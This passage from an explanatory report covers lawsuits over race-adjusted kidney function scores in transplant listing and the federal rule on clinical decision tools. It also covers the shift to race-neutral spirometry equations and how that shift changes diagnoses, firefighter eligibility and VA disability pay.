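|---|---|---|---|
| Randall v. UNOS and Cedars-Sinai | Central District of California | March 2024, on motions to dismiss | Survived dismissal: Title VI claim against UNOS, state civil rights claim against both, breach-of-trust claim against Cedars-Sinai |
| Welch v. UNOS and Vanderbilt | Middle District of Tennessee | February 2025, on dismissal and summary judgment | Left for a jury: Title VI claim against Vanderbilt, state civil rights claim against both. Ended: Title VI claim against UNOS |
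| Holt v. UNOS and others | Northern District of Georgia | February 2026, on UNOS's motion to dismiss | Survived dismissal: Title VI claim against UNOS |

None of these rulings found discrimination or ordered a payment, whereas the NFL's brain-injury settlement has a fund that pays former players. Welch asked Judge Waverly Crenshaw to find UNOS and Vanderbilt liable without a trial, but Crenshaw refused because Welch had argued the test for constitutional claims instead of the one for Title VI. The case was still going on in March 2025, according to *At Heart of Intentionality* (Offner, 2025), which also lists a suit in Washington, Maddox v. UNOS.

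Randall wants to represent other Black patients on the waiting list at Cedars-Sinai, in California and nationwide. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong heard his request for a class action in February 2026 but postponed the decision. The look-back may help him, since hospitals have already documented thousands of people who lost time. But it also shows how much their losses varied, which makes it harder to try their claims together.

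Word In Black reports that at least ten people had sued UNOS by March 2026. In September 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case of two of them, Deon Santos and Mark Thompson. According to Word In Black, the judge ruled that their allegations constituted racial discrimination, but the two men still have to prove them.

### Who answers for a shared formula

Researchers wrote the kidney formulas, laboratories ran them, hospitals sent the results to the transplant network, and UNOS's software ranked the candidates. Each can say that someone else made the decision. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that in September 2026 UNOS asked to be dropped from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores.

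UNOS had already made a version of this argument to Frimpong, saying that failing to forbid the race term was different from encouraging it. Frimpong acknowledged that this might be true but had to accept Randall's account at that stage. How well the argument works later in a case depends on what the patient has to prove. If he must show that UNOS's own policy discriminated, UNOS has a good defense because the policy neither required nor forbade the race term. But a court can also hold an organization liable for deliberate indifference, meaning that it knew of discrimination and let it continue. Under that standard, UNOS's failure to forbid the term can count against it. Crenshaw found evidence that UNOS knew hospitals were sending it scores with the race term and that a staff member had circulated an article questioning the term. This was enough to leave the state claim against UNOS for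 a jury.

Crenshaw rejected Welch's federal claim against UNOS for an unrelated reason. Title VI applies to organizations that the government subsidizes. The government pays UNOS under a contract to run the network, and Crenshaw concluded that a payment for services is not a subsidy. The claim had survived UNOS's motion to dismiss only because UNOS had not attached the contract. The Title VI claims against UNOS in California and Georgia have passed only the dismissal stage, so they could still fail for the same reason, although the Tennessee ruling does not bind those courts. If other judges agree with Crenshaw, Title VI will apply to the hospitals that followed the network's rules but not to UNOS, which ran the network.

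Hospitals are easier to sue under Title VI, and Vanderbilt did not dispute that it receives federal assistance. The claims for breach of fiduciary duty, or breach of trust, are harder to prove. Frimpong let Randall's claim go forward on the theory that a hospital can be liable for staff who failed to tell him about the race term or to correct his waiting time. Crenshaw ended Welch's claim because Welch had not shown which doctor did what, or that the doctor worked for Vanderbilt. A patient may struggle to identify who wronged him when many people handle a number.

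Neither Randall nor Welch sued a commercial laboratory or the researchers behind the formula. A laboratory could point out that it printed both values and left the choice to the doctor. Vanderbilt similarly argued in its defense that every patient's report carried both values. Crenshaw thought this did not address the issue, which was how the second value affected Black patients' chances of joining the list.

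### Intent and the standard of care

Vanderbilt also argued that hospitals across the country had used the race term, so using it could not show an intent to discriminate. Crenshaw did not accept this as a reason to end the case. He wrote in a footnote that Vanderbilt had likely met the standard of care, the ordinary practice of competent doctors. That would probably defeat a malpractice suit, but Welch was suing for discrimination, and a practice can be discriminatory even if it is common.

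The legal test for intent is whether the hospital acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A neutral policy that happens to hurt one group more does not meet this test. The race term was not neutral, since it applied only to patients recorded as Black.

Vanderbilt still has a serious argument for a jury. The term's purpose was to bring estimates closer to measured kidney function, and using it for that reason is different from wanting Black patients to wait longer. Crenshaw's opinion goes too far in calling the muscle theory behind the term "now-debunked," because the cause of the creatinine difference is still unsettled. Vanderbilt's argument is weaker for the years after July 2020, by which time it had rejected the term.

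Welch must also show that the race term prevented him from getting a kidney, or at least delayed it. His expert, David Cutler, reviewed 307 occasions when the network matched a donated kidney with candidates. Cutler concluded that without the race term, Welch would probably have had an offer by July 2019 and would certainly have had at least two later offers. Vanderbilt replied that registration depends on much more than one eGFR.

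In its look-back, the network assumed that Welch would have joined the list on the day of his 2011 blood test, but a jury can question that because the hospital did not begin registering him until 2019, more than a year after he started dialysis.

### When the time limit starts

Randall had two years to bring his Title VI claim and Welch had one, but the race term had affected their blood results long before that. UNOS argued that Randall's two years began when he started to gain waiting time, and that press releases and news coverage had put Welch on notice.

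Both judges instead counted the time limit for suing from when each man learned that the race term had affected him. Frimpong reasoned that a rejected job applicant knows at once that something went wrong, while a person on a waiting list, like Randall, expects to wait. Randall's two years therefore began in March 2023, when Cedars-Sinai wrote to its patients about the look-back, and Welch's year began in December 2023, when his surgeon told him about the 2,417 days. Crenshaw added that patients have no duty to suspect their doctors of racial discrimination and look for proof.

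Both judges relied on what the patients said they knew, which evidence at trial could contradict. Under their reasoning, the time limit for suing started when the look-back's notices told patients about the error. Tennessee's limit is one year, so a patient who first heard in December 2023 had until December 2024 to sue. People who left the list before the notices went out, or never joined it, may still have time to sue but have no obvious way to learn of the error. Some people "will probably never know this happened to them," Jazmin Evans said in The Markup's *is the patient black check this box for yes* (2025).

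### Corrections as evidence

Vanderbilt stopped reporting the race-adjusted value in July 2020, two years before the network banned it. In an email announcing the change, a senior executive told colleagues that the hospital was working to "identify and remove sources of racism." Crenshaw treated the email as evidence that Vanderbilt knew the term was discriminatory. Staff then drafted a notice to patients about an updated formula and a slight change in their results. The notice left out race because, according to an accompanying email, mentioning it might make patients trust the health system less. Crenshaw counted this as evidence that the hospital had tried to conceal the reason for the change.

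The network's ban had a similar effect in California. Frimpong reasoned that because UNOS had prohibited the race term in 2022, its earlier policies had plausibly "encouraged and allowed" it. The inference is weak, since organizations often ban things they previously had no policy on, but a claim only has to be plausible to survive dismissal.

A correction can therefore help the people who sue over the original error. Federal evidence rules generally bar using a later repair to prove fault but allow it for other purposes. Neither judge decided what a jury could hear. But much of the case against the hospitals concerns what they did after they knew about the error. Vanderbilt dropped the race term in 2020 but did not find Welch's lost waiting time until late 2023. Randall alleges that Cedars-Sinai did nothing about his waiting time for months after the ban.

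Crenshaw dismissed Welch's request for a court order against the use of the race term, partly because UNOS had already restored Welch's time. A hospital that drops a race term therefore has good legal reasons to recalculate old results quickly and to tell patients plainly why their numbers changed.

### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal assistance. The Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under it in the Federal Register on May 6, 2024. One section covers patient care decision support tools, which the government's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines as any tool, automated or not, that an organization uses to support clinical decisions. A kidney formula fits the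 definition, and so does an AI system, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* begins with a general ban on discriminating through such tools, which took effect on July 5, 2024. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations then had 300 days, until May 1, 2025, to comply with two further duties in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024):

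- They must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each of these tools, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule does not ban race as an input, so a hospital may be able to keep a race-based tool if it manages the risk. Hospitals must also identify the race-free 2021 kidney formula, because it uses age and sex. If a tool estimates illness from past use of health care and takes none of the listed traits as an input, hospitals do not have to identify it or manage its risk under these duties, and only the general ban applies.

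The rule's definition of federal assistance excludes procurement contracts, and the same exclusion ended Welch's federal claim against UNOS. A patient could argue that the rule also covers programs the department itself administers, and that the transplant network is one of them.

If the department finds that an organization discriminated, it can order a remedy for people who have since left the program and for people who would have joined it without the discrimination. The look-back helped neither group. Where one recipient of federal money controls another, the department can require either or both to act.

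The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. Its enforcement is less certain, because the department also issued a final rule in 2026 that ended the use of disparate impact under Title VI (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Disparate impact means judging a policy by its unequal effects, without proof of intent. The change should matter little to Randall, Welch and Holt, who already had to prove intent under Title VI. It could matter more for tools that disadvantage a group without using race, if the department now reads the general ban in Section 1557 more narrowly. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk should be less affected, because they depend on a tool's inputs.

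Hospitals still had many tools to review when those duties began. The Markup reports that in March 2025, 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation still used race or ethnicity in some way. The count included a common lung function test that changes the expected lung capacity for Black patients, which can make it harder for them to get on a transplant list. More specialties and institutions have since moved away from tools that use race or ethnicity, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

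## Replacing race-specific equations for lung function

The lung test in The Markup's count is spirometry. A patient takes the deepest possible breath and blows it hard into a tube, and the machine records two volumes in liters. Forced vital capacity (FVC) is all the air that comes out. Forced expiratory volume in one second (FEV1) is the part that comes out in the first second. An FEV1 that is low compared with the FVC points to obstruction, or narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A low FVC with a normal ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests restriction, meaning the lungs cannot fill properly.

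A spirometer directly measures the air a patient breathes out, whereas a kidney formula estimates GFR. The dispute about race in lung testing is over which healthy people to compare the patient with, and a better measurement cannot settle that.

### From liters to a normal or abnormal result

Tall people, men and young adults have larger lungs on average, so a volume in liters means little by itself. A reference equation gives the lung function expected in a healthy person of the patient's age, sex and height, which doctors call the predicted value. They compare the patient's result with it in one of two ways:

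percent of predicted = 100 × measured ÷ predicted

z-score = (measured − predicted) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely results vary among healthy people of the same age, sex and height. (The published equations also allow for lopsided distributions, which this simple version ignores.)

A common rule of thumb treats a result under 80 percent of the predicted value as abnormal. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed percentage labels too many women and older adults abnormal. The z-score avoids this problem. Its usual cut-off, the lower limit of normal, is −1.64, and only 5 percent of healthy people score below it. The American Thoracic Society, whose standards most US lung laboratories follow, admits that this cut-off is arbitrary. Its official statement on race, *Race and Ethnicity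 in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), adds that a result below the cut-off does not prove disease and a result above it does not rule disease out.

A race-specific equation predicts less air for a Black patient, so a lower measurement counts as normal. Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, gives the example of a 47-year-old woman, five feet five inches tall, whose FEV1 is 2.0 liters:

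| Reference equation | Predicted FEV1 | Percent of predicted | z-score | Lower limit of normal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 2.53 L | 79% | −1.46 | 1.93 L | Normal |
| White | 2.94 L | 68% | −2.43 | 2.31 L | Abnormal |

In Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*, Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist in San Francisco, recalls a worker who had severe symptoms but normal lung function scores. When the man mentioned that one of his parents was White, the staff changed his race in the computer, and the same breath measurements then indicated significant disability.

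A race-neutral equation makes the same prediction for people of the same age, sex and height, somewhere between the race-specific predictions for Black and White people. In an invented example, a Black man blows out 2.9 liters. The race-specific equation predicts 3.5 liters for him, so he is at 83 percent of predicted. A race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 liters, which puts him at 78 percent, below the 80 percent cut-off, with no change in his lungs. A White man of the same age and height blows out 3.1 liters. The equation for White people predicts 4.1 liters for him, so the race-neutral equation moves him from 76 percent to 84 percent, above the cut-off.

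Judged by z-score, the Black man might still count as normal. A race-neutral equation covers a more varied set of people, so its standard deviation is larger. Suppose it is 0.50 liters, compared with 0.45 for the race-specific equation. His lower limit of normal then rises from 2.76 liters to 2.88, which is still below his 2.9. The number of people a new equation reclassifies therefore depends partly on which kind of cut-off their doctors use.

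### Where the race-specific equations came from

In the 1840s the British physician John Hutchinson sorted lung measurements by occupation. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician in the American South who defended slavery, sorted them by race and claimed that Black people had a 20 percent deficiency. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould compared Black and White Union soldiers but did not consider that the formerly enslaved men had eaten worse, lived in more crowded camps and had more tuberculosis. Frederick Hoffman, a life insurance statistician, drew on Gould's work in 1896 to argue that Black people were physically inferior. The Black scholar Kelly Miller replied that social conditions affected the lungs. Bhakta and colleagues, who recount this history, say that it does not make today's users of the equations prejudiced.

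By the 1970s many people saw race adjustment as a protection. A 1978 federal standard for cotton dust proposed a 15 percent adjustment so that employers would not reject Black applicants based on breathing tests, although other data suggested a difference of 8 percent. The most influential figure, 13.2 percent, came from a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana by Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill. They reasoned that biology was the likely cause of the difference because their Black and White subjects lived and worked in similar conditions. But the men's working conditions as adults are little evidence of their conditions in childhood, when lungs grow.

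Khazanchi and colleagues note that the 1974 study also found that Black and White workers needed about the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise. If so, a liter of capacity supports the same work in anyone, which is a reason to use one standard for everyone when judging what a person can do.

In 1999 researchers published separate equations for White, African American and Mexican American people, based on a national health survey. A later analysis found that a single equation with a coefficient for African Americans, like the race term in the kidney formulas, would have been enough. The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research network, then pooled measurements from 74,187 healthy nonsmokers in 33 countries. Its 2012 equations, known as GLI-2012, covered White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. A fifth equation, GLI Other,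 was for everyone else and used the average of the other four equations' coefficients.

### How the average was made

GLI Global, the network's race-neutral equation dated 2022, uses the same data and statistical method as GLI-2012. Its only predictors are age, sex and standing height. White people made up 77 percent of the sample, so if the researchers had simply dropped race, the result would have mostly reflected White people's lung function. The researchers therefore gave each person an inverse probability weight to increase the influence of underrepresented groups, according to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*.

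The simplest such weight is one divided by the group's share of the sample. Each African American participant then counts about 16 times as much as each White participant, and each group contributes a quarter of the total weight. The last column of the table continues the invented example, with a prediction for a man of the same age and height in each group.

| Group | People in the data | Share of the data | Invented prediction |
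|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57,395 | 77.4% | 4.1 L |
| Southeast Asian | 8,255 | 11.1% | 3.4 L |
| Northeast Asian | 4,992 | 6.7% | 3.8 L |
| African American | 3,545 | 4.8% | 3.5 L |

Weighting the four groups equally gives an average prediction of 3.7 liters, which puts the man who blows out 2.9 liters at 78 percent of predicted. Weighting each group by its share of the data raises the average to almost 4.0 liters and lowers him to 73 percent. The measurements provide no basis for choosing between these weights. Equal weights match neither the US population nor the world's, and they depend on the choice to divide people into these four groups. The kidney refit had the same problem, since its results depended on the share of Black participants.

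Lovinsky-Desir, who sat on the ATS panel, describes GLI Global as race-neutral "in application, not in construction." The data behind it also leave out many of the world's populations. The Black participants were African Americans, and Bhakta and colleagues doubt that these participants' results apply to people in Africa.

Researchers must also choose what "healthy" means. The GLI participants did not smoke and reported no respiratory symptoms, but some had grown up with polluted air, poor food or childhood infections, all of which can stunt the lungs. Averaging across groups keeps the effects of these exposures in the norm and applies them to everyone. A norm based on people who had avoided such harm would be higher and would count more people of every race as abnormal. Some panel members asked whether researchers could use the White equation as such a benchmark. It would be a poor one if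 part of the difference between groups is not caused by harm.

### How the ATS reached its recommendation

The ATS held a workshop on race in lung testing in 2021. Its standards then recommended race-specific equations, and the participants could not agree on whether to change them. Some feared that a change would harm patients. They kept discussing the question for nearly two years, according to UCSF Health's *New ATS Recommendation*, and in that time researchers published five studies that the panel considered strong evidence.

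The society approved the new statement in February 2023, and its European counterpart endorsed it the next month. Of the 33 participants, 30 recommended that laboratories use a race-neutral average equation, and the statement recommends GLI Global. One of the three dissenters thought that ancestral climates had produced heritable differences in body proportions, and that comparing patients with people of their own race served them better. The second worried that the change would reduce precision. The third agreed with dropping race-specific equations but objected to GLI Global because its developers had used racial categories to build it.

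Bhakta and colleagues attached unusual warnings to their recommendation. They said they had not consulted patients, unlike the kidney task force, which included some as members. They also did not know how many people had results near a cut-off, and they asked for a wider review of the medical, employment and insurance decisions that rely on the test. They wrote that anyone who wants to keep using race carries the "burden of proof of benefit," while Manski puts the burden on those who want race removed. When the evidence shows little difference between two equations, who bears the burden can decide which one is used.

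A few months later, the ATS joined three other North American societies in a much more hesitant review of the evidence. Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, found the research limited and warned of unintended consequences. Several people, including Bhakta, worked on both documents, so the difference in tone probably reflects how hard the question was to decide.

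### Whether race-neutral results predict illness better

Switching to a race-neutral equation does little to help identify which of two Black patients is sicker. Raising the prediction from 3.5 liters to 3.7 lowers every similar patient's percentage of the predicted value by the same proportion, so their order hardly changes. The switch mainly changes how Black patients rank against everyone else. Studies of "better prediction" therefore mostly test whether a Black patient and a White patient with the same score have the same outlook.

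Black and White patients with the same lung function score have more similar survival when a single equation is used for both. Bhakta and colleagues cite four American studies that found this, two of which used the White equation instead of an average. They also concede that the result may be a coincidence. Black Americans die younger on average, mostly from causes other than lung disease, so lowering their scores on any test, even one of grip strength, would bring the scores closer to the death rates.

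Evidence about the lungs themselves is more persuasive:

- In a study of people who had smoked, race-neutral scores matched symptoms, airway structure and physical capacity more closely than race-specific scores did.
- Another study found that Black and White people with similar FEV1 scores had more similar rates of emphysema, a form of lung damage visible on scans, when researchers used a race-neutral equation.
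- Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, found no advantage for race-specific equations in explaining breathlessness or abnormal chest scans.
- For predicting who would develop chronic lung disease, the two kinds of equation performed equally well.

In a group of COPD patients, measurements not adjusted for age, sex or race predicted symptoms, physical capacity and emphysema as well as race-specific scores did. This is evidence against race-specific equations, but it also raises doubt about how much any reference equation adds for people already known to be ill. Overall, the studies provide no evidence that race-specific equations help doctors predict these outcomes. There is less support for the claim that race-neutral equations predict them better, because the associations are weak and most of the data come from Black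 and White Americans.

### The Massachusetts General study

Darshali Vyas, who led the 2020 critique *Hidden in Plain Sight*, later tested the new equation at her own hospital in Boston. For *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), Vyas, Zhao and colleagues used the records of 24,662 adults who had repeated spirometry at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. They scored each patient's first test with both GLI-2012 and GLI Global, using the lower limit of normal as the cut-off.

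Of the 988 Black patients, 190 (19.2 percent) went from normal to abnormal on FEV1, FVC or both. Of the 22,297 White patients, 3,348 (15.0 percent) went from abnormal to normal on at least one measure. The analysis left out Asian patients because hospital records did not distinguish Northeast from Southeast Asian ancestry, a distinction GLI-2012 requires.

The researchers then asked whether the new labels were right. They reasoned that diseased lungs should get worse faster than healthy ones, and compared the average yearly loss of FEV1 in each group:

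| Patients | Normal under both | Label changed | Abnormal under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.59% | 2.06% | 1.89% |
| White | 1.97% | 1.82% | 2.45% |

The Black patients newly labeled abnormal resemble those who were labeled abnormal all along, and the White patients newly labeled normal resemble those who were always labeled normal. The data are too weak to support Vyas and colleagues' conclusion that the new labels appear to be accurate. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the plausible range for annual decline among the newly abnormal Black patients, from 0.64 to 3.47 percent, includes the figures for both of the other Black groups. The paper's summary is therefore misleading when it describes these patients as having "accelerated lung function decline."

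The FVC results don't fit the theory either. Black patients whose FVC became abnormal lost 1.08 percent a year, about the same as those who stayed normal (1.16 percent). Among White patients, those with an abnormal FVC under both equations lost the least. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or stopped coming, which would leave healthier ones in the data. That could well be true, but losing those patients could have distorted the FEV1 results too. Half the patients had less than 2.6 years of follow-up, and smoking history was missing for about a third.

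The study is more useful for counting who changes category. A multicenter study that Healio (2024) covered also found large shifts. When the researchers weighted each racial group equally, the race-neutral equation changed the interpretation for 10.2 percent of people, and the share of Black patients with an abnormal result rose by about a third. Obstruction became more common only among White patients, rising from 19.7 to 21.6 percent. Doctors diagnose obstruction from the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which varies little by race, so most of the reclassification in other groups involves possible restriction or disease severity.

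### The critics' case

Black people have lung function 12 to 15 percent lower than White people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. The difference is undisputed. Critics of the change argue that if the cause is harmless, such as longer legs and a shorter trunk at the same height, a race-neutral equation will classify healthy Black people as abnormal, and some of them will have needless scans. It will also classify the lungs of some White people with early disease as normal.

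If poverty, pollution or poor medical care causes the difference in average lung function between Black and white people, a race-specific equation harms Black patients by treating the effects of those conditions as normal for them. Choosing between equations would be easier if researchers knew how much of the difference each cause explains.

The GLI researchers who built the new equation reanalyzed an American survey using sitting height, which reflects trunk length. They reported in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) that this made predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial groups. One earlier study had found that sitting height explained up to 40 percent of the remaining variation. A review of many studies found that social and economic factors explained between 2 and 43 percent of the Black–White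 difference in FEV1.

In studies of White people, children and young adults from poor backgrounds have an FEV1 about 0.4 liters lower than those from better-off ones. That is about the same as the gap between the two predictions for Lovinsky-Desir's patient. But an effect of this size would explain the entire racial gap only if nearly all Black people were poor and nearly all White people were not. The studies may underestimate the effect of social conditions, because income and education are crude measures of what a child breathed and ate. The cause of the racial gap is unsettled, as it is with creatinine in kidney testing.

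Nirav Bhakta, the panel's co-chair, told UCSF Health that people within a racial group vary so much that a separate equation for each group gives only "an illusion of precision." The variation is real, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a group average can improve predictions even when individuals vary widely around it. That is why height is in the equation. GLI Global's wider limits of normal suggest that leaving out race does reduce precision somewhat. A better argument for the change is that knowing precisely what is typical for a group has little value if the typical result includes preventable damage.

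Many laboratories in Britain used to cut their predictions by 10 to 15 percent for patients of African or Asian ancestry. In *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, the British physiologist Mike Hughes (2024) repeats a compromise he suggested 13 years earlier, which is to mention the patient's ethnic origin in the report without adjusting the numbers for it. A doctor could then consider this when interpreting a borderline result, but two doctors might interpret the same result differently, and the patient would not know why.

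Other proposals try to avoid the problem. If a patient had spirometry at about age 25, when the lungs are largest, later results could be compared with that one. A measure called FEV1Q divides the patient's FEV1 by a fixed volume for each sex, close to the lowest doctors see in patients. It predicts deaths and COPD flare-ups better than the usual scores, but it cannot show whether a result is unusual for someone of the patient's age and height.

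### Changing the machines

When a company such as Labcorp changed its kidney formula, one update covered doctors' offices across the country. No single update could do this for spirometry, because patients have to blow into a machine on site, and thousands of laboratories and clinics have their own. A product manager at Vyaire, which makes spirometers, told Harvard Public Health that the company supplied the new equation as a free software patch. But laboratories with outdated versions of Windows needed a full upgrade, and some machines were so old that their owners had to replace them.

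Boston Medical Center combined the change with an equipment upgrade that took a year. Staff had to connect the new machines to the hospital's records and explain the new scores to the many kinds of specialists who use them. Jennifer Winget, who runs the tests there, was glad to stop asking patients for their race. The question had upset some patients, and others had given different answers on different visits, which could change their results under the old equations.

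As in kidney care, switching equations can look like a change in the patient. The man in the invented example falls from 83 to 78 percent of predicted on his chart. This is easier to fix than with many models, because the machine stores the measured liters and staff can use them to recalculate every earlier score. Doctors can also track the liters directly. However, recalculating the scores is not a full look-back, because it does not change past decisions.

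Many machines did not have GLI Global at first, but they often had GLI Other, which makes nearly identical predictions and so works as a stopgap. GLI Other has narrower limits of normal, so a few patients will have abnormal results under it but normal results under GLI Global. *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* notes that there are now six GLI equations for spirometry, four race-specific and two race-neutral. A laboratory that reports using "GLI" may therefore mean any of them.

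The change also covers only part of a full lung exam. Doctors often measure total lung capacity, which they need to confirm restriction, and diffusing capacity, or how easily gas passes from the lungs into the blood. The GLI equations for both come from White populations, according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. The ATS told laboratories to stop adjusting these results for race but had no multiracial average to offer. A single report may therefore compare a Black patient's FVC with values from a mixed population and her total lung capacity with values from a White one. The second comparison is stricter, so the two results can disagree even if both measurements are accurate.

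By the end of June 2025, Britain's Association for Respiratory Technology and Physiology, whose members run lung laboratories, had also endorsed GLI Global for spirometry. According to Respiratory Futures' *ARTP releases new race neutral position statement* (2025), laboratories no longer need to know a patient's race, will have to recalculate old results, and can use GLI Other where a machine lacks GLI Global. The association left the methods of interpretation unchanged, so laboratories will apply the same cut-offs to different scores.

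### How many laboratories have switched

The best recent American figures come from a small survey by Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*. They wrote to 231 lung specialists between February and May 2024, and 66 replied. Of the 63 who answered the question about their own laboratory, 54 percent said it used a race-neutral equation, 30 percent said it used a race-specific one, and the rest did not know. In an earlier survey of 47 heads of lung departments, six months after the ATS recommendation, the figure for race-neutral equations was 66 percent.

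Nearly all of the specialists in the 2024 survey worked at academic hospitals, which tend to adopt new recommendations early, so adoption across the country was probably lower. In May 2026, *Intention to Treat* (2026), a podcast from the medical journal NEJM, reported that most US hospitals still used race-corrected spirometers, though its episode summary gives no count. If that is right, lung laboratories are well behind kidney laboratories, two-thirds of which had switched within two years.

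Opposition among specialists does not seem to be the main reason. In a 2021 survey, a majority had favored race-specific equations, but in the survey by Brems and colleagues, 64 percent recommended race-neutral equations and only 9 percent wanted race-specific ones alone. Support for race-neutral equations was much higher among those whose laboratory had already switched, either because experience reassured them or because supporters had pushed for the change. Only about half of those who answered could correctly say how a Black patient's score would compare with a matching White patient's under each kind of equation.

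The largest reversal came at the Veterans Health Administration, which paused its switch to race-neutral equations in January 2024 over concern that the new scores would keep Black patients from lung cancer surgery. About 30 percent of its lung laboratories had already switched, so veterans with the same breathing test result were subject to different norms depending on where they took the test. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (Sporn, Conner and colleagues, 2024), written from a veterans' hospital in Chicago, urged the administration to go ahead.

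Some institutions could not switch completely. Khazanchi and colleagues report that, as of July 2025, federal rules on workplace safety and veterans' benefits still required race-based equations in certain programs. A hospital that uses the new equation to treat patients may have to interpret the same test results with the old one when it fills in a government form.

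## Jobs, disability pay and surgery that depend on lung-function results

Fire departments use breathing tests to decide whether applicants can do the job, and benefits offices use them to decide how much to pay people with damaged lungs. A low score hurts the applicant but helps the claimant. The race-neutral reference equation lowers most Black patients' scores and raises most White patients' scores, so people in both groups gain from some decisions and lose from others.

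This example treats the invented predictions from the previous section as predictions of FEV1, the volume of air a person can forcefully exhale in one second. The race-specific equations predict 3.5 liters for a Black man and 4.1 for a White man of the same age and height, and the race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 for both. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives a disability rating of 10 percent for an FEV1 between 71 and 80 percent of the predicted value, and 30 percent for one between 56 and 70. The National Fire Protection Association's standard disqualifies anyone below 70 percent from firefighting. Both organizations also consider other results, which this example leaves out.

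| | Measured FEV1 | Percent of predicted, old → new | Disability rating | Firefighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.55 L | 73% → 69% | 10% → 30% | Eligible → disqualified |
| White man | 2.70 L | 66% → 73% | 30% → 10% | Disqualified → eligible |

The Black man gains money and loses the job, and the White man loses money and can now apply.

### Projected changes across the United States

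In 2024 James Diao, who had led the national projection for the kidney formula, published the fullest estimate of these effects with his team in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gathered breathing tests from 369,077 people in two US health surveys, a study of heart disease, the UK Biobank and the transplant network's records of lung-transplant candidates. They scored the tests with the race-specific GLI-2012 equations and with GLI Global, then applied the cut-offs that doctors, employers and the VA use. For the national figures, they used one survey that tested 17,067 people between 2007 and 2012, and weighted it to represent 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79.

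All the numbers in the table are projections. Nobody observed a diagnosis, a hiring decision or a payment changing.

| Projected net change | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million | −1.37 million | −304,000 |
| Obstruction | +110,000 | +2.01 million | +349,000 | −392,000 |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million | −85,000 | +6,000 |
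| Moderate to severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 | −38,000 | +41,000 |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million | −181,000 | +72,000 |
| VA disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$524 million | −$46 million | +$279 million |

The largest shift, shown in the first row, is in findings of low volumes without obstruction, which usually lead to more tests. These findings would rise by 141 percent among Black people and fall by 69 percent among White people. Some of the smaller changes, such as the rise in obstruction among Black people, could be due to chance. In total, 12.5 million people would move into or out of a category of lung impairment, and 2.05 million people with COPD would change grade.

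Many of these people would never notice, because most Americans never take a lung-function test and the firefighting row covers all working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, although the country has only about a million active firefighters. Diao said in Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024) that many of those who would fail the standard have no intention of fighting fires.

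The VA questioned the estimates and expected a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024). It was probably right about the dollar totals. The estimates are that payments would rise 17.1 percent for Black veterans and fall 1.15 percent for White veterans, which implies that the two groups already receive about $52 billion a year for lung impairment. That would be a large part of all VA disability pay, yet lung conditions make up less than 5 percent of service-connected disabilities. The total is probably this high because the team assigned a payment to every veteran whose score met the schedule, including those who had never made a claim.

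Among Black veterans whose disability pay would rise, 78 percent would gain either $1,991 or $4,110 a year, and about 3 percent would gain $27,600. White veterans whose pay would fall would lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year.

Diao's team also tested which equations were better at picking out people with breathing symptoms, hospital stays, new lung disease or an early death. They used the C statistic, the chance that a random person with the outcome has a worse score than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For breathlessness on exertion, the C statistic was 0.634 with the race-specific equations and 0.632 with the race-neutral one. The gap was about as small for every other outcome.

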